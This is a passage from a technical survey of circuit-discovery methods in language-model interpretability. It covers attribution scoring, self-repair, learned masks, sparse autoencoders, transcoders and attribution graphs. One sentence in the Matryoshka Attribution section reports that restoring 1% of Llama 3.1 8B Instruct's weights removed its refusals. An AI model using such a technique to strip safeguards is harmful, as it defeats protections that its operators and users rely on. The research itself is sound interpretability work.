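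Treating parts of the model as constants also causes errors. Suppose the counterfactual value in the worked example is 2 instead of 0. The output is 1 with either the original or the counterfactual value, so the true effect is 0, and attribution patching and integrated gradients both give 0. RelP gives (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 0.33, so it can disagree with EAP-IG about whether a component matters. The attention rule holds the attention weights constant, so no credit passes back through a head's queries and keys, and a component gets none for changing where a later head attends. In Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers by changing where they attend.

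Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, independently developed the same scoring rule. They describe it as ordinary gradient attribution in a replacement model that gives the same output as the original on the prompt but has linear operations in place of the non-linear ones. They use the replacement only for scoring and test the resulting circuit in the original model. In their experiments, RelP took one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and they report that it also did best on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

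### Methods that don't patch in a counterfactual

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) splits each activation into two parts and follows both through the model. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) usually start by splitting a component's output into an irrelevant part, its mean over a set of prompts, and a relevant part, its deviation from that mean. The relevant part that reaches a later component or the logits measures the first component's contribution.

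Linear steps are easy to split because the model's matrices can act on each part separately. CD-T divides any added constant between the parts according to their sizes. Attention is harder to split because it multiplies activations. Suppose a query is 3, of which 2 is relevant, and a key is 4, of which 3 is relevant. Their product is 12, of which CD-T counts 2 × 3 = 6 as relevant. It counts the other 6 as irrelevant, including the products of a relevant part and an irrelevant part.

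Hsu and colleagues say that their equations involve no approximation, and the two parts do always add up to the real activation. But assigning the mixed terms to the irrelevant part is a convention, and a different one would give different scores. CD-T can score heads separately at each token position and needs no gradients. On IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, it separated the heads in the hand-traced circuits from the rest with an average score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Hsu and colleagues report that it took seconds where ACDC often took hours, though EAP was about as fast as CD-T.

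Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method (2024) needs only one ordinary forward pass. Starting from the predicted token, it splits each activation into the vectors that add up to it, keeps the ones that contribute most, and repeats the process for the components that produced them. Because the method uses no second prompt for contrast, the routes can include components that do the same thing on any text, which patching against a similar prompt would leave out. Mueller and colleagues count it among the circuit-finding methods that their benchmark is meant to compare.

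### Turning scores into a circuit

ACDC returns a circuit directly, but the other methods return a list of scores, so researchers must then decide which edges to keep. Syed and colleagues keep those with the highest absolute scores. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* describes how to choose the number of edges with a binary search for the smallest set that reaches a target.

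The highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit. A component with no path to the output cannot affect the answer, and one with no incoming edges receives only counterfactual values. Hanna and colleagues remove such parts before testing a circuit. For subject–verb agreement, this removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

They therefore use a greedy algorithm that starts at the output. At each step it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. This guarantees that every component in the circuit has a path to the output, but the algorithm does not account for strong edges that become available only after a weak one is added.

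Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, instead used integer linear programming to choose all the edges together. The program maximises the total score within a limit on the number of edges and requires every component between the input and the output to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

A made-up graph with two components, A and B, shows the difference. Its connections have scores of 0.9 for input→A, 0.8 for A→B, 0.3 for A→output and 0.2 for B→output. The table shows what is left after removing unconnected parts.

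| Selection rule | At most two edges | At most three edges |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | nothing | input→A→output (total 1.2) |
| Greedy | input→A→output (1.2) | input→A→output (1.2) |
| Integer programming | input→A→output (1.2) | input→A→B→output (1.9) |

Edges can be ranked by their signed or absolute scores. An edge with a negative score lowers the model's performance on the task. Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores because harmful components, such as the negative name movers, are part of how the model behaves. In ACDC, the output measure determines whether such components are kept. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on logit difference, it never found the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing a harmful edge raises the logit difference and ACDC therefore discards the edge.

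Mueller and colleagues argue that both aims are legitimate but need different measures. For circuits meant to match the full model, they use the area between 1 and the faithfulness curve, and rank edges by absolute score. For circuits meant to contain whatever helps, they use the area under the curve, where higher is better, and rank edges by signed score. The second measure can go far above 1. It was about 5.6 for Gemma 2 2B on IOI, so the circuits did the task much more strongly than the full model. Such a circuit describes what the model does poorly, though it may still be useful as a list of helpful parts.

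Nikankin and colleagues proposed two further changes, both starting from EAP-IG scores. One deals with edges whose scores change sign from one sample of prompts to another, as 9.1% of edges did in GPT-2 small on IOI. They resample the prompts ten times (bootstrapping), calculate a confidence interval for each edge's score, and keep the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a cutoff. Their formula divides the spread of the resampled scores by the square root of the number of resamples. This makes the nominal 95% interval about three times narrower than a standard bootstrap interval, so the filter is more lenient than one using the standard interval.

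The other change combines signed and absolute ranking. With a limit of 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, for example, the method first selects the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then selects the 40 with the highest absolute scores from the rest.

Nikankin and colleagues tested six pairs of models and tasks and found modest gains. For matching the full model, they combined integer programming with the ratio and beat the greedy algorithm on four of the six. On IOI, the score for GPT-2 small improved from 0.031 to 0.029, while the score for Gemma 2 2B worsened from 0.066 to 0.076. For the area under the curve, they combined integer programming with bootstrapping and again won on four of six. Bootstrapping alone, on validation data, raised the area under the curve in all six cases but improved the match to the full model in only two, both with Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2 small on IOI, it made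 the match less than half as good. Favoring stable scores also helped in the wider competition they entered. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out unstable components and combining several methods were particularly effective.

Integer programming becomes slow as the number of edges grows, which kept Nikankin and colleagues from testing the largest model in the benchmark. They also found that its circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy algorithm's but were not much more faithful. They take this to mean that the scores are still inaccurate estimates of the edges' true importance. Adding scores up also assumes that each edge contributes independently, which is false when one component can compensate for the loss of another or has an effect only in combination with another.

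## Searching for sets of components that work together

Individual scores can be misleading even when only two components matter. Suppose components A and B each equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and a later component combines them in one of three ways. The table shows how far the output falls when A, B or both take their counterfactual values.

| Output | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both | Joint effect minus the sum of separate effects |
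|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate: 1 if either part is on | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND gate: 1 only if both parts are on | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the OR gate, a search that patches one part at a time discards both parts, even though the output depends only on them. With the AND gate, the search keeps both, but their individual scores add up to twice the effect of patching both together. The individual scores predict this joint effect only for the plain sum.

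*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) used ACDC to look for all three patterns on the IOI task. In the AND gates, the edges entering a component almost always came from heads with different functions. The OR gates usually joined functions in nearby layers, while the sums spanned the longest distances and often involved MLP blocks.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The name mover heads in the IOI circuit behave much like one input to an OR gate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated all three in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating the eight backup name movers as well had 1.9 times the effect expected from adding up the individual effects.

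This kind of compensation is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023 after finding that later layers can make up for the loss of an earlier one. Some of it comes from normalisation, because removing one component changes how the model rescales the others' outputs.

A backup that stays inactive until it is needed is especially hard to find. Suppose B turns on only when A is off, and the output is the larger of the two. In the intact model, A is 1 and B is 0, so ablating B changes nothing and the gradient with respect to B is zero. A component with no role would look the same. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases can exist, so no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a backup from a component with no role.

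The method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's ablation effect twice, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen set of heads. It ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 after A is removed.

With the three name movers as the chosen set, the ranking separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The best score from the intact model alone was 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Attribution patching also reached 0.94 when Gong and colleagues compared its scores before and after removing the name movers, so the comparison seems to matter more than how each effect is estimated. But the method requires knowing the primary heads in advance, and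 the top of the ranking still contained many heads that are not documented backups.

### Interaction terms in the indirect effect

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that ordinary activation patching scores always include a term for such dependencies. In the notation used earlier for the two patching directions:

m(x) − m(x, with h from x′) = [m(x′, with h from x) − m(x′)] + interaction

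The left side is the necessity effect and the bracket is the sufficiency effect. The interaction is the necessity effect minus the sufficiency effect, and it measures how much the component's effect depends on which prompt the rest of the model is processing. For the head in the earlier example, the two effects were 1.8 and 0.6, so the interaction was 1.2. Each part of the OR gate has a sufficiency effect of 1 and an interaction of −1, so its necessity effect is 0. Each part of the AND gate has a necessity effect of 1, which comes entirely from the interaction.

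The interaction term can be large. The most important name mover in GPT-2 small has a sufficiency effect of 2.58, the highest of all 144 heads, but an interaction of −2.28 leaves it with a necessity effect of 0.29, which ranks 12th. Four backup heads that act like name movers fall from between 4th and 12th place by sufficiency to between 15th and 128th by necessity.

Ranking by sufficiency instead has the opposite problem, because it ranks heads too low if they matter only when other parts of the circuit are active too. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by necessity, but only one is in the top 26 by sufficiency.

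A negative interaction doesn't show which other components are responsible. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured the four backups again, three had almost the same effect as before, so they don't seem to take over when the name movers fail. The effect of another backup head, outside this group, did rise, from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues use a different kind of ablation and measure changes across the whole output distribution, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

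The interaction is exactly zero when changing the prompt leaves either the component or everything that bypasses it unchanged. It is also exactly zero when the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it add together in the output, as they do when the later computation is linear over the range in question. The interaction is likely to be small when the two prompts are very similar.

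Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by correlating the necessity and sufficiency rankings of GPT-2 small's heads. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the counterfactual only changes a word between singular and plural. It was 0.92 for IOI with swapped names and 0.51 with three unrelated names. On Greater-Than it was 0.51, and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. But swapped names hide the induction heads, so a small interaction is not a good enough reason to choose them.

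Tests on compiled models may make the problem look smaller than it is. Of 129 Tracr programs in a benchmark repository, 99 had essentially no interaction at any component. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions, which keeps most effects separate.

When a search patches several components together, the joint effect includes their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group among them. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact but lower it once the circuit is ablated.

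Testing every subset of components is impractical because n components have 2^n subsets. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10^43, and testing each one would require running the model on every prompt. The count alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might skip most subsets. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. Researchers have used gradient descent to search for good sets without listing them all.

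### Learned masks

A learned mask gives every component or edge a number α between 0 and 1, and trains all of these numbers together while the model's weights stay fixed. At 1 the part keeps its own activation, and at 0 it takes the replacement value:

masked activation = α × own value + (1 − α) × replacement value

Training usually minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = difference from the full model's output + λ × number of parts kept

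The first term rewards faithfulness and the second rewards sparsity. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. With λ = 0.1, the losses for the two gates are:

| Parts kept | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| One | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Neither | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The mask correctly keeps both parts of the AND gate. It keeps only one part of the OR gate, and the loss is the same whether that part is A or B. One part is enough to reproduce the output, so a search for a small faithful circuit tends to leave out the backup. A search for a small set whose removal destroys the behaviour would instead select both parts of the OR gate but only one part of the AND gate.

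Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021 as a way to mask a model's weights, and later researchers applied it to components. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which masks edges, and Li and Janson introduced Uniform Gradient Sampling, which also learns which edges to keep. Many mask methods use a "hard concrete" distribution, which can produce values of exactly 0 or 1 and still provide a gradient for training.

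*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes mask training as computationally demanding and unstable, partly because the sparsity term needs careful tuning. Each value of λ also produces just one circuit, so comparing circuits of different sizes requires training a new mask for each size.

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) searches for circuits without counterfactual prompts by mixing each activation with random noise that has the same mean and variance as that activation over a batch of prompts. Training keeps the output close to the full model's while limiting how much information gets through, and the circuit consists of the parts that end up with the least noise. The choice of batch still matters, because anything that is the same on every prompt in the batch survives in the mean.

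On IOI, IBCircuit recovered the hand-traced heads better than ACDC, attribution patching or subnetwork probing. On Greater-Than, it did worse than ACDC, both at recovering the known heads and at keeping the behaviour with few heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that having many valid answers makes that task harder to learn. They also tried replacing the noise with a hard-concrete mask on Greater-Than. With the mask, circuits of fewer than about 45 heads gave more probability to valid years than they did with the noise, but the noise did better in larger circuits.

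### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution replaces the sparsity penalty with a budget that changes at random during training, so that one run ranks the components for circuits of every size. Each component has a score, initially 0, and every training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random budget k between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Add the same constant to every score and squeeze the results into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function. Choose the constant so that the resulting mask values add up to k.
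3. Run the model with each activation blended according to its mask value.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the output measure.

For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every value rises with k, so smaller circuits always fit inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the name.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match a version of integrated gradients. Further training corrects this estimate based on how well the model performs when many components are partly replaced at once.

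On the hidden test set of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the edge version averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best entry. However, the measure gives higher scores to circuits that perform the task more strongly than the full model, and the method was trained to maximise the logit difference. The result is therefore much better evidence that the method finds components that help with the task than that its circuits match the model.

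The same procedure can rank changes to a model's weights. Arora and colleagues trained it on a judge's scores for whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused a request. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of weights to their values before fine-tuning removed the refusals while preserving the model's capabilities.

### JuntaLearner

Matryoshka Attribution replaces everything outside a candidate circuit, whereas JuntaLearner usually patches the candidate circuit itself and looks for the sets that do the most damage. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, built it to find components that matter in combination. Each attention head starts with a trainable number of 0, and training proceeds as follows:

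1. **Draw sets.** Add random noise to every head's number and take the k highest. Repeat to get several sets.
2. **Pin witnesses, if wanted.** For each set, choose some of the heads downstream of it at random and hold them at their values from the original run. These heads are called witnesses, and they cannot compensate for the patch.
3. **Score the sets.** Give the heads in each set their counterfactual values and measure how far the logit difference falls. All other heads compute as usual.
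4. **Update.** Adjust the numbers so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
5. **Shrink the sets.** Move to a smaller k once the leading heads stop changing or the steps for that size run out. The default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Starting with large sets makes it possible to find OR gates, because a set of one head can never include both heads of a gate. At the start, when every head is equally likely to be drawn, about one in 54 random sets of 20 heads in GPT-2 small includes any given pair. Using smaller sets later helps separate the heads that matter from those that were only drawn alongside them.

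The final numbers would rank heads poorly because the optimiser rescales each head's updates, which mostly removes information about the size of its effect. JuntaLearner therefore ranks heads by the gradients recorded throughout training, after giving each step equal weight and capping unusually large values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these as engineering choices that do not follow from their causal definitions.

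Witnesses solve the problem of the inactive backup. If the backup B is held at 0 while A is ablated, the output falls from 1 to 0 and A gets full credit. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 without witnesses, compared with 0.14 for the primary ones. Averaging over many choices of witnesses reversed the order, giving 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

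Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over these 15 combinations of task and model, with extra weight on small circuits. Specificity here is the damage to the circuit's own task minus the average damage to the other tasks.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each combination and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
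| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The results in the top row are optimistic because Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the settings for each combination using the same score they report. The default settings clearly beat the gradient methods on average but were almost level with exact patching of single heads ranked by signed effect. So scoring heads individually, despite its theoretical problems, worked nearly as well on these tasks when the effects were measured exactly and their signs were kept.

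The results of comparing JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution reflect the difference in how the two methods are trained. With its default settings, JuntaLearner did better on necessity in 12 of the 15 combinations, while Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness in eight.

JuntaLearner saves time mainly on larger models. It was two to eight times slower than exact patching on the two smaller models, but on the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. Exact patching needs a run for each of that model's 1,024 heads on every pair of prompts, while the compute JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts.

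The evidence for its two main ideas is weaker than the IOI example suggests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their training runs to estimate each setting's effect. Shrinking the sets was better than training on single heads on all three measures in all three models, but every estimated gain was smaller than one standard deviation.

Pinning all available witnesses lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved specificity but reduced necessity and faithfulness. The default settings pin no witnesses in any of the models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues can't yet explain when witnesses help. Their main experiments also cover only attention heads, so they provide little evidence about interactions that involve MLP blocks.

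### Searches meant to transfer to new tasks

All the methods so far start from scratch for each new task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trains one small network by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small's graph. The search begins with the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. At each step, the network can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

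Khadka trained it on four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then tested it on seven other tasks without further training. Its circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on gendered pronouns but only 0.826 on a simple syllogism. They also contained most of the components that earlier researchers had named, although this is a lenient test for circuits with hundreds of edges in a model with 156 components. There is stronger evidence from nine of ten tasks, where the circuits were at least as faithful as circuits made of the same number of top-scoring edges, so the network had learned something beyond the scores it started with.

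Khadka compared the learned search with ACDC on ten tasks, allowing the learned search extra training on the seven new ones. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten, including Greater-Than, where its circuit had 84 edges and the learned search's had 464. The learned search took about 2,500 runs of the model per task, compared with 3,400 to nearly 20,000 for ACDC, but the extra training added roughly 40,000 runs for each new task. Khadka also had to leave out induction, because a faithful circuit needed a starting set of about 16,000 edges, far more than the network could handle.

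In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) use known circuits to train a graph neural network, which lets connected parts of a graph exchange information, to predict whether each edge belongs to the circuit. They use the graph because two edges entering the same component can interact, so it helps to judge them together.

The network was trained and selected using 25 small transformers with known circuits, then tested on 16 others. Each transformer had been trained to preserve the computation and known circuit of a Tracr program, with weights closer to those of conventionally trained models than Tracr's own weights are. On the test models, the median score for separating circuit edges from other edges was 0.946. It was 0.926 when edges couldn't exchange information, so most of the performance came from the features of individual edges. A second method, which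 trains a new mask generator for each model and task instead of transferring one, scored 0.950.

Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to these artificial models. The approach would be hard to extend to real language models because the network learns from correct circuits, and researchers have no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for models trained on ordinary text.

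## Tracing circuits through neurons and learned features

A circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks shows where a model computes something, but often not what it computes there. After patching had located the IOI heads, for example, people still had to work out what each one did. One MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and processes every token, so finding the block in a circuit reveals little about its role in the task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) avoids whole heads and blocks for this reason.

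Smaller units can make that step easier. If a search on subject–verb agreement selects a unit that is active only on plural nouns, the unit's role is fairly easy to guess. Neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but superposition makes many of them respond to unrelated things. Most researchers therefore turned to learned features first, and arguments for going back to neurons came later.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

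A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that activation and adds up the results. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

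Here x is the activation vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the SAE's reconstruction error. Training penalises both the size of this error and the total feature activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional activation is (3.1, 2.0), three features have directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and b = 0. Feature activations of 1.5, 2.5 and 0 give a reconstruction of (3.0, 2.0), with an error of (0.1, 0). There are more features than dimensions, as superposition requires, but only two features are active.

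A transcoder has the same two parts but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

feature activations = σ(W_enc × MLP input + b_enc)

predicted MLP output = W_dec × feature activations + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the activations to zero. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, which makes connections between features easier to trace. If one SAE describes the vector before the block and another describes the vector after it, an early feature influences a later one through all the block's neurons, and the size of that influence depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces the block, so its features take their input directly from the residual stream and add their output directly to it.

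*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) explains that similar features often appear in several layers, which fills a circuit with near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this duplication because each of its features takes its input at one layer but helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

A drawback of cross-layer transcoders is their size. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Each layer's features have a separate decoder matrix for that layer and every later one, which makes 136 matrices and about 18 billion decoder weights, more than ten times as many weights as the model has. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the stored activations took up about 4 terabytes after compression.

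### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues were among the first to search for circuits made of SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model from EleutherAI. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. They treated each feature and each SAE's error as a node at each token position, scored the nodes by integrated gradients, and kept those above a threshold. They did the same for the edges.

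They tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of "neurons" needed about 1,500 to account for half. Paid raters also found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. (By neuron, Marks and colleagues mean any single dimension of an activation vector, not only a hidden unit of an MLP block.)

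The node count somewhat understates the circuit's complexity. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry much more information than one feature, and performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes. They also left the first two layers intact in this test, because early features respond to particular words that may not recur in new prompts. The circuit they annotated in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes, few enough for a person to read comfortably, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that it covered about a fifth of the behaviour.

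In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues examined whether people could use the features to fix a classifier. It was supposed to identify from a text whether a person was a professor or a nurse, but gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one. In a procedure they call SHIFT, they found the classifier's feature circuit, had a person judge which features were irrelevant to profession, and ablated those features.

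The table gives accuracies on balanced data, where gender no longer predicts profession. A gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's answers carry no information about gender. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any single group, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
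| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best case with neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ideal reference classifier | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is better evidence than interpretability ratings, because the labels were informative enough to change how the classifier generalised. But the model was tiny, and gender is easier to recognise in a list of features than a bias that nobody has a word for would be.

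### How to build an attribution graph

Marks and colleagues estimated how each node affects the output over a whole dataset. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, instead explain one prediction on one prompt, and use transcoders to make the links between features easy to calculate. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The steps are:

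1. **Replace the MLP blocks.** Train a cross-layer transcoder, or one transcoder per layer, to predict the blocks' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues used up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku.
2. **Fix the prompt.** Run the original model on one prompt. Record where each head attends and how much each normalisation layer rescales the stream, then hold these values constant.
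3. **Add error nodes.** Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from an MLP block's real output, add the difference back as a separate node.
4. **Calculate the edges.** Multiply the source's activation by the weight of all the paths that lead from it to the target. With attention and normalisation held constant, this weight is a fixed number for the prompt.
5. **Prune.** Remove nodes and edges that have little direct or indirect influence on the output.
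6. **Group.** Collect features that seem to play the same role into "supernodes", and name them.
7. **Intervene.** Change the features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the target is a feature at the last position that promotes the word "Austin". With invented values, its incoming edges might be:

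| Source | Activation | Path weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| "Capital city" feature | 3.0 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| "Oklahoma" feature | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Error nodes | | | +0.3 |
| **Total input** | | | **2.9** |

In the work of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature's activation equals its total input if that input exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, the "Austin" feature's total input of 2.9 gives it an activation of 2.9. Switching off the "Texas" feature lowers that input to 0.9, so the "Austin" activation drops to zero. Step 7 tests predictions of this kind.

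The path weights come from the model's matrices. Suppose the "Texas" feature is active at the word "Dallas", so only attention heads can carry its output to the last position. Two heads attend to "Dallas" from there, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. After each head transforms it, the feature's output would add 0.5 to the target per unit of attention. The path weight is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. In practice, one backward pass from the target gives the weights for all its sources.

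About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the grouping step is necessary.

Anthropic later released an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed for building these graphs. Researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features.

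### What the graph leaves out

The graph's output matches the original model's exactly by construction, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. Even a useless transcoder would give an exact match. A more informative check is to run the replacement model without the error nodes or the frozen values. Ameisen and colleagues did this on prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, and their largest transcoder gave the same top token half the time.

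Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any trace that reaches one stops there. The transcoder features that Draye and colleagues trained for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The graph can show that the unexplained part matters, but not what it represents or where it came from.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, as in RelP, the graph shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost nothing from "National". They suspect that "National" affects the answer mainly by changing where heads attend. Kamath and colleagues have since proposed a way to trace attention patterns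 to features, but Draye and colleagues still freeze the patterns in their 2026 library and list the extension as future work.

The graph also applies only to a single prompt. The replacement model has fixed connections between features, called global weights, which in principle describe mechanisms that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found many of these weights hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. However, they used global weights to study the addition of small numbers.

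These gaps make it important to test the graph in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this and report that the effects of their interventions were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built graphs for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts images, but ran all their interventions on a version with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. Those experiments can confirm how the replacement works, but the original could still work differently.

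### Circuits made of neurons

Learned features take a lot of training and introduce errors. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because neurons seemed too hard to interpret and neuron circuits too large. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenged the belief about circuit size. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons had used the wrong neurons and a poor scoring method.

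Their first point is about which part of the MLP block to analyze. Marks and colleagues used the dimensions of the block's output, which the second matrix produces by mixing the hidden units together. There is no reason to expect a single dimension of that output to mean anything, just as in the residual stream, whereas the hidden units are more likely to line up with features.

Arora and colleagues compared hidden units, output dimensions and SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on the same four agreement tasks. They chose the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts per task and tested them on 40 others. When nodes were scored by integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

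The second change was to score the neurons with RelP instead. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. This closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP helped those SAEs only slightly and didn't help SAEs trained on the residual stream. The neuron circuits also needed no error nodes, while the SAE circuits could include them.

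The result held without counterfactual prompts, and Arora and colleagues report supporting results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Connections between neurons were harder to reduce. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers had to keep about a tenth of the possible edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8.

The experiment shows that circuits can be small without learned features, which removes one argument for using them. It does not show that individual neurons are as easy to interpret as features. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the automatic search returned 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Arora and colleagues then picked out by hand 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Scaling five of the six groups up or down changed the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably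 complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

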